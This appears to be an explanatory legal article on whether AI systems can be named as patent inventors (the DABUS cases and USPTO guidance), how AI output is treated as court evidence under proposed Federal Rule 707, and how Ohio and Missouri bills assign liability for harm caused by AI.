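Stephen Thaler, who also tried to register a copyright for his Creativity Machine, says another of his systems, DABUS, invented a light for attracting attention in an emergency and a food container with a fractal wall. From 2018 he applied for patents in many countries and named DABUS as the inventor. He said he had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, and that it had itself recognised that its ideas were new.

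No American or British court checked Thaler's claim that a machine had invented something alone. The patent offices in both countries accepted the claim for the purposes of the case, so the judges ruled on what would follow if it were true.

The US case was easier. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, noted that since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something. Congress did not define "individual", but the Supreme Court had held that the word ordinarily means a human being. The Act also uses "himself or herself" for the inventor, not "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe the invention is theirs. Thaler had signed that statement on DABUS's behalf.

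Thaler relied on another section, under which "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent. The judges answered that such a person must still meet the Act's definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation. The court called this argument speculative, and irrelevant because the Act's text was clear. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 24 April 2023, as Mallesons' *DABUS dismissed again!* reports.

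The statute therefore decided the matter more directly than in copyright, where judges had to infer that an "author" is human.

### Britain, where Thaler's honesty counted against him

Britain's Patents Act defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention and does not specify that the deviser must be human. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), however, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Act.

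Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court replied that this rule applies to physical things, and an invention is not physical. But it said the case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

Two days later, Thaler named himself as the inventor in a related application. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of Justice held that his claim to be the inventor was "obviously defective" because his own papers contradicted it. In November 2025 the court refused him permission to appeal, though he could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

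### Germany and Switzerland let Thaler name himself

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, also requires a human inventor, but in *DABUS* (2024) it let the application continue. It accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected a version that named Thaler but described the invention as "created by an artificial intelligence called DABUS", because this cast doubt on whether he was the inventor.

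Under the German test, a person can qualify as the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result, even if it was not inventive by itself. The court did not decide whether building or owning the system is enough, or whether someone must train it for the task, start the search or choose among the results. It reasoned that some human contribution could always be found, because no known system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

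Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court went further in June 2025 and accepted Thaler himself as the inventor. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI system's data processing, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for the patent. Thaler met this test, partly because he had supplied data and training. The Swiss office had to resume its examination on that basis, but the container still had to be new and not obvious to receive a patent.

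Swiss law does not define "inventor". In *B-2532/2024* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) inferred the term's meaning from other rules, such as the requirement to state the inventor's first name, surname and place of residence, and the rule that patent rights pass to heirs.

### Rulings elsewhere and the prospects for new laws

| Country | Main decision | What settled it | Result for Thaler |
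|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Circuit, 2022 | "Individual" in the Patent Act | Refused, having named no human |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, 2023 | Judges' reading of "inventor" | Refused, later also when he named himself |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Judges' reading of "inventor" | May be named as the person who prompted DABUS |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, 2025 | Judges' reading of "inventor" | May be named as inventor |
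| Canada | Patent Appeal Board, 2025 | The board's reading of Canadian patent law | Refused |
| Japan | Supreme Court, 2026 | Judges' reading of the Patent Act | Refused |
| South Africa | Patent office, 2021 | No examination of inventorship | Patent granted with DABUS named |

South Africa's grant means little, because its patent office checks only that an application meets formal requirements, as Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs Dream of Being an Inventor* explains. In Australia, a single judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but the full court overturned that decision the next year. Canada's Patent Appeal Board added that an AI system cannot hold or assign rights, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor*.

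In Japan, the Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that the Patent Act provides only for inventions made by natural persons. According to Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu's *AI Update*, the ruling suggests that courts cannot extend inventorship to AI on their own. The Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026. SOFTIC, a Japanese body concerned with software law, hopes legislators will now settle whether AI-generated inventions deserve protection. The government has taken up the subject, and *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) notes that the Cabinet Office published a new intellectual property programme after the 2025 judgment.

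A law that only defined inventors as natural persons would change little in any of these countries except South Africa. In US patent law, for example, "individual" already means a natural person. The British government decided in 2022 to leave patent law alone for the time being. A Swiss federal review reached the same conclusion in February 2025, reasoning that the rapid growth in patent applications for AI-based inventions showed that the system was working. That growth is evidence of demand for these patents, but not that the named inventors did the inventing. A statute would be more useful if it settled how much a human must contribute.

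### Conception, and two sets of guidance

American courts ask who conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make the invention without extensive research or experiments.

The US Patent Office first explained how inventorship rules apply to AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), that guidance borrowed the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the invention and do more than explain what is already well known. In effect, the Office assessed the human's contribution as if the AI system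 were a joint inventor, although the system could not be named as one.

The Office withdrew this approach in November 2025. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), an AI system is a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. The *Pannu* factors apply only when deciding whether two or more people are joint inventors. If only one person worked with AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention.

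Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to grant patents more readily. Yet the new test could be stricter if a court took it literally. Suppose an engineer works out half of a new valve and an AI system works out the other half. The engineer's half could be a significant contribution under the 2024 guidance, which would make the engineer the inventor, but under the 2025 guidance the engineer must have conceived the whole valve.

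The engineer could answer that anyone who reads and understands the AI system's half has the complete idea in mind, and that no other mind had it first. The guidance partly supports this argument, because it allows inventors to use ideas from elsewhere. It cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision that Samuel Morse was still the inventor of the telegraph even though he had consulted books and scientists. But Morse combined what he learned into something new. Someone who receives a finished design from an AI system has learned of an invention, which does not normally count as making one.

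The Federal Circuit expressly left open whether inventions made with AI's help can be patented. The Patent Office's guidance does not bind the court, so it will remain uncertain which reading is right until the court rules.

### The chemist and the molecule

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system to find a drug that blocks a certain enzyme. The system proposes one new molecule and a routine way to make it. The chemist makes the molecule, tests it and finds that it works. The chemist's company applies for a patent on it and names the chemist as the inventor.

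On the traditional test, the chemist probably did not conceive the molecule, because the chemist had only a goal and the AI system produced the structure. Making a molecule by a routine method and confirming that it works takes skill and labour, but it comes after conception. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, a company's scientists had the idea of using the drug against the virus and asked government scientists to test it. The Federal Circuit held that the government scientists were not joint inventors on most of the patents, because the company's scientists had already formed the complete idea. The chemist's role is like that of the government scientists, except that the idea came from an AI system instead of other people.

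The Office could still grant the patent. It presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an examiner would have no reason to ask who thought of the structure. But if a rival company wanted to sell the drug years later and obtained the chemist's exchange with the AI system, a court could then hold the patent invalid.

A few changes to the story would put the chemist in a much better position:

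- The AI system's molecule is toxic, and the chemist works out which part to replace. The chemist conceived the new version and can patent it.
- Nobody knows how to make the molecule, and the chemist devises a method that takes more than ordinary skill. The method is patentable if it is new and not obvious. The chemist may be an inventor of the molecule too, because the Federal Circuit held in 2012 that inventing such a method can count as a contribution to the compound itself.
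- The chemist notices during testing that the molecule also treats a different disease. The chemist can claim that use, but not the molecule.

The human's original request to the AI system also matters. The law firm Nixon Peabody compares two examples. In the first, a person gives the system particular patients' genetic data and tells it to find genes that meet set conditions, so the human has already designed the search. In the second, a person asks the system for possible treatments in all available cancer data, and the firm would look for creative selection or testing by a human afterwards. Its advice on testing seems optimistic if the tests are routine.

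The chemist would have a better chance in Germany, where starting the search and choosing the result might count as enough influence. The Swiss test is harder to apply because the chemist recognised the invention, but typing one request may not be a substantial contribution to the data processing.

If no human qualifies as the inventor, the company can keep some inventions secret. That works for a factory process but not for a drug, which any competitor can buy and analyse. US law protects a drug with a new active ingredient from most generic competition for about five years, whether or not it has a patent, but a patent lasts much longer. AI may find a molecule cheaply, but the clinical trials cost just as much as if a human had found it. The case for protecting AI's output is therefore stronger for drugs than for the pictures discussed under copyright.

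### An algorithm with almost no human ideas in it

The rule is even harder to apply in an imaginary case from computer science. Three researchers publish a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. They state that an AI model supplied all the main ideas, and that they only checked, simplified and clarified the result.

The paper alone would not raise a patent question, because an algorithm on its own is generally too abstract to patent in the United States. The question would arise if the same statement appeared in the file for a patent on a network router that used the algorithm. The three researchers fully understand the method and could describe every step, but they have said that its main ideas came from the model. Checking those ideas resembles the chemist's testing. Simplifying them might make the researchers inventors of the simpler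 version, if the changes were more than routine.

Such a case would also make it harder to defend the German court's assumption that a human contribution can always be found. The assumption might still be literally true, because somebody would have to give the model the problem. But if that was all a person did, calling it a significant influence would make almost any user an inventor.

### Will applicants exaggerate what the humans did?

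Researchers still get credit for a result if they admit that AI supplied the ideas, but a patent applicant who admits this may lose the patent. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate the human contribution, and patent offices cannot easily detect the exaggeration. A lawyer for the UK office told the Supreme Court that the office does not check whether a named inventor exists. The office would not have objected if Thaler had named himself at the start. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) says that other applicants are certainly already naming humans for inventions that AI created.

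The fear is justified, though it is hard to know how often this happens. Some applicants will sincerely believe that they invented what they only recognised as good. Under US law, applicants who deliberately lie in an oath can face up to five years in prison, and deceiving the Patent Office can make a patent unenforceable. These threats matter most for valuable patents, since competitors rarely spend money challenging the others. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that buyers and investors should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk when valuing a patent. That would give companies a reason to keep evidence of what their staff contributed, but it would not help a small competitor who cannot afford to challenge a doubtful patent.

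The High Court judge in Thaler's case suggested considering a rule that applicants must identify AI-generated inventions. He believed the US Patent Office already had one, but he was relying on its 2024 guidance, which the Office withdrew less than three months after his judgment. The replacement guidance contains no such rule.

A duty to disclose AI's role in an invention would give examiners something to question, but few applicants would disclose it if doing so meant losing the patent. The duty would also need to cover something narrower than the use of AI, such as whether an AI system first proposed the specific solution in a claim, because otherwise nearly every research company would have to report it.

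Disclosure would work better alongside a test that honest applicants can pass. Germany comes closest, since Thaler could admit that he had prompted DABUS and still be named as the inventor. But a very low threshold would give people patents for ideas they merely asked for. A legislature could instead create a shorter term of protection for inventions that no human conceived and give it to whoever paid for the development. Applicants would then have less to gain from falsely naming a human inventor.

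## Can an AI system testify in court?

An AI system cannot be a witness in a US federal court, because a witness must be a person and take an oath. But lawyers can show a jury an AI system's output, and the rule against hearsay, which excludes many second-hand statements by humans, probably does not exclude it. The federal judiciary has worked for more than three years on a rule to cover such evidence, but has put its latest draft on hold.

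### What a witness has to be

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal courts, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. The judiciary drafted the federal rules, and Congress enacted them in 1975. Committees of judges and lawyers have written most of the amendments since. An amendment takes effect if the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress does not block it.

Under Rule 601, every "person" may be a witness unless another rule bars them. The rules do not define the word, but even a corporation has to send a human to speak for it. Witnesses other than experts may describe only what they know first-hand. All witnesses must swear or affirm to tell the truth and can go to prison for lying.

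The oath is harder for an AI system to satisfy than the requirement of first-hand knowledge. A self-driving car's software arguably has something like first-hand knowledge of a crash that its cameras recorded, but a court cannot enforce an oath by imprisoning software for perjury.

A witness must also answer questions from the other side's lawyer, who can expose mistakes, bias and gaps in memory. A lawyer could type questions into a chatbot in the courtroom, but the answers would come from a new run of the program, possibly of a newer version. The chatbot's explanation of an earlier answer might have little to do with how it reached that answer.

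Courts faced a similar problem with police tracking dogs. The handler testifies about the dog's training and record, and the defence questions the handler. The nearest equivalent for AI is an engineer who knows how often the system is wrong, but the current rules do not clearly require that engineer to testify.

### How AI output gets around the hearsay rule

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. If a bystander told a police officer that a van ran a red light, the officer generally cannot repeat this in court to prove that the van did so. The bystander has to testify in court and face cross-examination, unless an exception applies.

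Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. A machine is not a person, so its output is not a statement and cannot be hearsay. A law like Tennessee's, which excludes AI from the definition of "person", supports the same conclusion. If anything, denying AI systems personhood makes their output easier to use as evidence.

A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Google Earth in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). A man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors showed the jury a satellite image with a tack at the coordinates one of the agents had recorded. The court held that the tack was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though a tack placed and labelled by hand would have been.

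That result makes sense for a program that plots coordinates the same way every time, but less sense for a system that judges whether a blurry face on a video belongs to the defendant. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

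The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks American evidence rules can mostly handle AI. Experts already have to show that their AI tools are reliable. But no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). A judge could exclude such testimony as more misleading than useful, but wouldn't have to.

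Bellin proposes treating AI output as hearsay, which would exclude it by default. This rule would be simple and would protect defendants, but rule-makers would need to add exceptions for routine output that nobody seriously disputes, such as an automatic transcript of a clear recording.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee borrowed from the rules on experts instead. Rule 702 lets an expert give an opinion only if it is likely to be reliable, and the judge checks this before the jury hears the opinion. The committee worried that a lawyer could avoid the check by presenting a system's output without an expert. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition system and report the match without knowing how the system works.

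The draft of Rule 707 published in August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and wrote the requirements out. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it:

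- will help the judge or jury decide the case;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Under the revised draft, that party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice and would "ordinarily" need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The rule would not apply to facts that courts accept without proof.

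Under the committee's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but an expert could overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it has a low error rate. This is a reasonable compromise. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, so strictly requiring an explanation would exclude even systems that testing has shown to be very accurate.

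### The objections to the rule

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters saw no problem to solve. One January witness had searched the case law and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. The search does not refute them, because it covered only generative AI, which excludes tools such as facial recognition, and because trial judges often rule on evidence without a written opinion.

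The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant, according to *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) on LexVisio, the website of a firm that refers expert witnesses. The objection has some merit, since judges can already exclude unreliable AI output, but the rule would require them to check its reliability.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that promotes free enterprise, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence, not less. Setting conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert could indeed encourage lawyers to offer it. The May draft largely addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert.

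*Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, objected that the comparison with experts is wrong because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That description is accurate, but a juror who hears that a system matched the defendant's face will use the information much as they would an expert's opinion.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The new definition of AI is not much narrower. It includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives, so it could cover a satnav's estimated arrival time.

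The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for further comment until experts had looked at it. In June its parent committee also took no action, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

A symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule was needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. Shelving the rule would be a mistake even if the critics are right that such evidence is rare, because the rule would then impose little burden. It would be a bigger mistake if such evidence turns out to be common.

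### Fake evidence, and rules outside the federal courts

Rule 707 would cover evidence that everyone knows came from AI, but not deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images passed off as real. Currently, a recording is usually admissible if a reasonable juror could find it authentic, and a witness who says "that's his voice" may be enough.

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, a party who objects that an item is a deepfake would first need evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. Only fifteen of the judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey had dealt with deepfake issues.

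Louisiana's legislature acted sooner, with Act 250 of 2025, which requires lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to verify that their evidence is authentic. Lawyers who offer evidence they should have known was false or artificially manipulated, without disclosing this, can be punished for contempt and face professional discipline. The law is aimed at deception, so it does little about errors in an AI analysis offered in good faith.

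A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would go further in criminal cases by requiring independent evidence to support anything AI created. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it. An expert in that case had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and the judge got three different figures after putting a similar question to Copilot on three court computers. The decision does not bind other courts. In Canada, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

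In England, under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, prosecutors cannot use the output unless someone proves that the information was accurate. But courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and such evidence can be hard for a defendant to find. Hundreds of sub-postmasters were convicted of theft or false accounting because courts trusted the Post Office's faulty Horizon software.

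The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, is more concerned that AI will change what human witnesses say. In an interim report in early 2026, it proposed requiring lawyers to declare that nobody had used AI to generate or reword the evidence in a trial witness statement. Experts would have to disclose any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. The council can only recommend rules, and a separate committee of judges and lawyers writes them.

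A witness statement should contain the witness's own words, and a chatbot asked to tidy one up might turn "I think it was blue" into "the car was blue". The declaration would be less useful if witnesses consulted a chatbot before speaking to a lawyer, because the lawyer might never find out.

### An AI reconstruction of a car crash

Suppose a van hits Ben's car at a junction and Ben sues the van's owner. Ben's lawyer gives an AI tool photographs, dashcam footage and a bystander's written account. The tool produces an animation and estimates that the van was doing 48 mph in a 35 mph zone.

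| Rule | Who wrote it | Effect on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rules 601–603, witnesses | Federal judiciary, enacted by Congress | The tool cannot testify |
| Federal Rule 801, hearsay | Federal judiciary, enacted by Congress | Covers the bystander's account but not the tool's estimate |
| Federal Rules 901 and 902, authenticity | Enacted by Congress, later amended by the judiciary | Ben must show that the tool produced the animation by a process that gives accurate results, and a written certificate may be enough |
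| Federal Rule 702, experts | Enacted by Congress, later amended by the judiciary | Applies if an engineer relies on the tool |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Advisory committee of judges and lawyers | Would apply the same test without an engineer, but would usually require one |
| Louisiana's Act 250 | State legislature | In a Louisiana court, the lawyer must check that the footage is authentic |
| English proposal on experts | Civil Justice Council, as a recommendation | In an English court, an engineer would disclose the use of the tool |

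If an engineer testifies, the van owner's lawyer can ask how accurate the tool was on crashes where the speed was known. If its estimates were within 8 mph, the van was probably doing between 40 and 56 mph, and so was speeding. If the margin were 15 mph, the range would start at 33 mph and the estimate would be much weaker evidence of speeding. If Ben's crash happened at night and in rain, the lawyer should also ask whether the tests included crashes in those conditions.

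Without an engineer to testify, Ben's lawyer might call the paralegal who uploaded the files. Non-experts cannot give opinions that need technical knowledge, but the paralegal would only be reporting what the tool produced. Judges might disagree about whether to admit this testimony or exclude it as misleading. Under the May draft of Rule 707, Ben would almost certainly need the engineer.

Either way, the bystander's account is a problem if the tool used it to calculate the speed, because the jury would then be hearing the bystander's claim as a number. An engineer may rely on hearsay if other experts in the field reasonably would, but the lawyer would do better to run the tool again without the account.

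The engineer could also calculate the speed by conventional methods and use the animation only to illustrate the result. Rule 107, which the judiciary added in 2024, allows this unless the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the animation's usefulness.

Enhancing video with AI risks making it inadmissible. In a 2024 murder case, *State v. Puloka*, a judge in Washington State refused to admit phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI, because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. Such software adds detail that the camera never recorded.

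### The AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written. The video opened with a disclosure that AI had recreated Pelkey, and it included a message forgiving Horcasitas.

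The likeness was not a witness. It appeared at sentencing, where courts apply the rules of evidence much more loosely than at trial and victims' families may speak about their loss.

Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI", and called the forgiveness genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in court cases, saw no major legal problem at the time, partly because the video was shown to a judge rather than a jury, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025).

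On appeal, the state and the victim's family argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, the judges could intervene only if they found a fundamental error, which they did.

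The court accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video but objected to the synthetic part because it presented Wales's imagined statements as coming directly from Pelkey (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). Disclosing that the video was AI-generated did not solve this problem. Lang knew it was AI-generated and still spoke of "his obvious forgiveness".

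The court's reasoning about harm is less convincing. A message of forgiveness would normally help a defendant, and Lang said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. The court admitted that it could not tell precisely how the video had affected the sentence. Still, seeing a likeable victim apparently alive may have made the killing seem worse, and Horcasitas could not challenge words that Pelkey never said.

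The ruling is a precedent in Arizona but does not bind other states. It still lets families speak for themselves. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes Wales as saying that her brother's sentiment "does not change". She is prepared to read the same words aloud herself at the new sentencing, which had no date as of early October.

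## When an AI system causes harm, who pays?

The person or company that built or used the AI system usually pays if the victim can prove that it was careless, sold a defective product or broke a contract. Otherwise the victim normally bears the loss. A personhood ban does not change this. The AI system itself owes nothing under a ban, but the court still has to work out which person or company must pay.

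Suppose a clinic in Idaho uses an AI system that recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. Idaho's ban confirms that the injured patient cannot sue the system, which has no money to pay damages. The patient still has to prove that the clinic was careless to follow the recommendation or that the developer sold a defective system, and the ban makes neither claim easier to prove. The bans in Utah, Tennessee and North Dakota would not help either.

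### The liability rules in the Ohio and Missouri bills

Under Ohio's HB 469, an AI system is never liable for the harm it causes. Responsibility falls on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused the system. The developer or manufacturer may be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. A user's misuse does not make the developer liable unless the developer was negligent or the design was defective.

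If a landlord's screening tool wrongly labels an applicant a convicted felon, the landlord is liable to the applicant. The developer is liable only if someone proves that the developer was negligent or the tool was defective.

Like Missouri's, the bill attributes the assets an AI system generates to those responsible for the system, including developers. A developer could therefore claim a share of the system's earnings without sharing the owner's responsibility for the harm it causes.

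Failing to supervise an AI system and guard against foreseeable risks could count as negligence by its owner. Under Ohio's bill, risk assessments "may be required", but the bill does not specify who could require them. The Missouri Senate's committee version of SB 1012 gives that power to the courts and the attorney general. It also sends accident reports to the attorney general, while Ohio's bill refers only to "the relevant authorities". Missouri's reporting rules also cover near misses that create a substantial risk of serious harm. Such reports could be valuable evidence for victims, but neither bill gives victims a right to see them.

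The committee version of Missouri's bill divides liability much as Ohio's does and adds two rules against blaming the AI system. Nobody could avoid liability by attributing harm solely to a system's "autonomous or emergent behavior", and any contract term that assigned responsibility exclusively to an AI system would be void. The sponsor, Joe Nicola, told a Senate committee that Missouri law would not allow anyone to say "It's the machine's fault", according to Government Technology's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes*.

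The rule about contracts would achieve little. A software company that wants to avoid paying writes a contract that caps what it can owe a customer at, say, a year's fees, rather than one that says its AI system is responsible. NetChoice, a technology trade association, complained about a "prohibition on contractual liability limitations" in its testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026). The committee's text contains no such prohibition, so the cap would still apply.

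### Who counts as an owner, and does fault matter?

Ohio's bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. This includes every developer. Read literally, the definition makes developers responsible for all the harm their systems do, although the bill's next paragraph limits their liability.

A court could avoid the contradiction by relying on the words "who directed or employed the AI", since a developer that only sold a system did neither. That reading would fit a comment by the sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, who said in an article carried by News From The States that "we're not gonna blame these companies" if their software is correct. But many developers run their systems on their own servers and arguably employ the AI every time a customer uses it, so deleting "creates" from the definition would solve only part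 of the problem.

A Missouri House committee replaced "owner" with "deployer" in its version of the bill, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, but kept the definition, including "creates". It also added a new mistake, a clause under which wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer". The drafters presumably meant the deployer, because otherwise developers would not be liable for their own wrongdoing. The committee approved this text 10 to 0, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*.

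The same version of the bill, called the AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act, would absolve negligent developers and deployers of punitive damages and "any criminal wrongdoing" if they had followed a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

It is also unclear whether owners and users must be at fault to be liable. Ohio's bill makes them responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" and does not mention carelessness. Strohacker, in an analysis for the legislature, likewise summarises the bill as holding users liable for harm the AI system causes. If fault is not required, a volunteer who used a chatbot to translate a safety leaflet would have to pay for an injury caused by a mistranslation, even if no reasonable person would have spotted the error. The Consumer Choice Center makes a similar objection about defamatory output.

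However, the bill also says that poor supervision can count as negligence. That rule would add little if owners were liable no matter how careful they had been. A judge could therefore decide that "responsibility" only identifies whom to sue, and that the victim must still prove fault. Ohio's budget analyst predicted that the bill might make these cases easier for courts (Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*), but as drafted it would raise two new legal questions.

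Liability without fault can reasonably be defended for businesses that profit from AI agents. A business can insure against an agent's errors more easily than a stranger can, and the law already imposes this kind of liability for some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The argument does not extend to the volunteer with the leaflet, but Ohio's bill covers both because it does not define "user".

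### Making the parent company pay

When a court makes a company's owners pay its debts because they abused its separate status, lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. The Ohio and Missouri bills list the same three grounds for doing so, and any one of them is enough:

- Someone deliberately gave an AI-related subsidiary or shell company too little money, to avoid paying damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
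- The parent company or a "key stakeholder" directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself.

Suppose a retailer puts its delivery robots in a subsidiary with $20,000, and a robot injures someone, who is owed $900,000 in damages. If internal emails show that the retailer chose $20,000 to limit what victims could collect, the victim can pursue the retailer for the other $880,000. If the retailer only underestimated the danger, the first ground fails because nobody intended to evade payment, and the victim would need evidence for one of the other grounds.

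Under Missouri's committee version, courts "may pierce the corporate veil" on these grounds if an AI system causes significant harm. Ohio's bill instead uses the list to limit veil-piercing, so a parent company is not liable that way for violations of the bill unless the victim proves one of the grounds. Ohio's courts already pierce the veil in some cases of fraud and illegality, so the bill could make it harder to hold a parent company liable in a case that fits the existing rules but not the new list. A victim might avoid this by suing for ordinary negligence, since the list applies only to violations of the bill.

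Both bills then bar companies from using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI. A victim could argue that every parent company relying on limited liability is doing that, which would make the list pointless. Missouri's version defines a stakeholder as anyone "with a vested interest in the system", so if a subsidiary was deliberately underfunded, a court could conceivably hold a large investor liable who had nothing to do with the decision.

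### The version Missouri's Senate passed

The Senate passed SB 1012 on 6 May 2026, but a House committee voted "Do Not Pass" six days later (FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*).

By then senators had rewritten much of it. According to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026), an individual who used an AI system without controlling it would face the same liability as if no AI had been involved, which would protect the volunteer with the leaflet. Doctors and other licensed professionals would have to exercise their own judgment and would answer for an AI-assisted mistake as they would for any other. The official summary no longer lists the three grounds for piercing the veil, though it keeps the general rule against using corporate protections to evade responsibility.

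The new version also provided that nothing in its section on AI responsibility would "create or expand civil liability". The bill the Senate passed therefore mostly required courts to keep applying existing law. This undermines NetChoice's main complaint, made on the day of the House vote, that the bill exposed companies to unlimited liability for harm they could not foresee.

NetChoice objected most strongly to a clause that treated AI systems as products. It argued that product liability law is suited to physical goods that fail in predictable ways. The clause could have mattered, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and a victim of a defective product does not always have to prove carelessness. But the same clause ruled out expanding liability, so if calling AI a product gave victims a new claim, a judge would have had to decide which part of the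 clause to follow.

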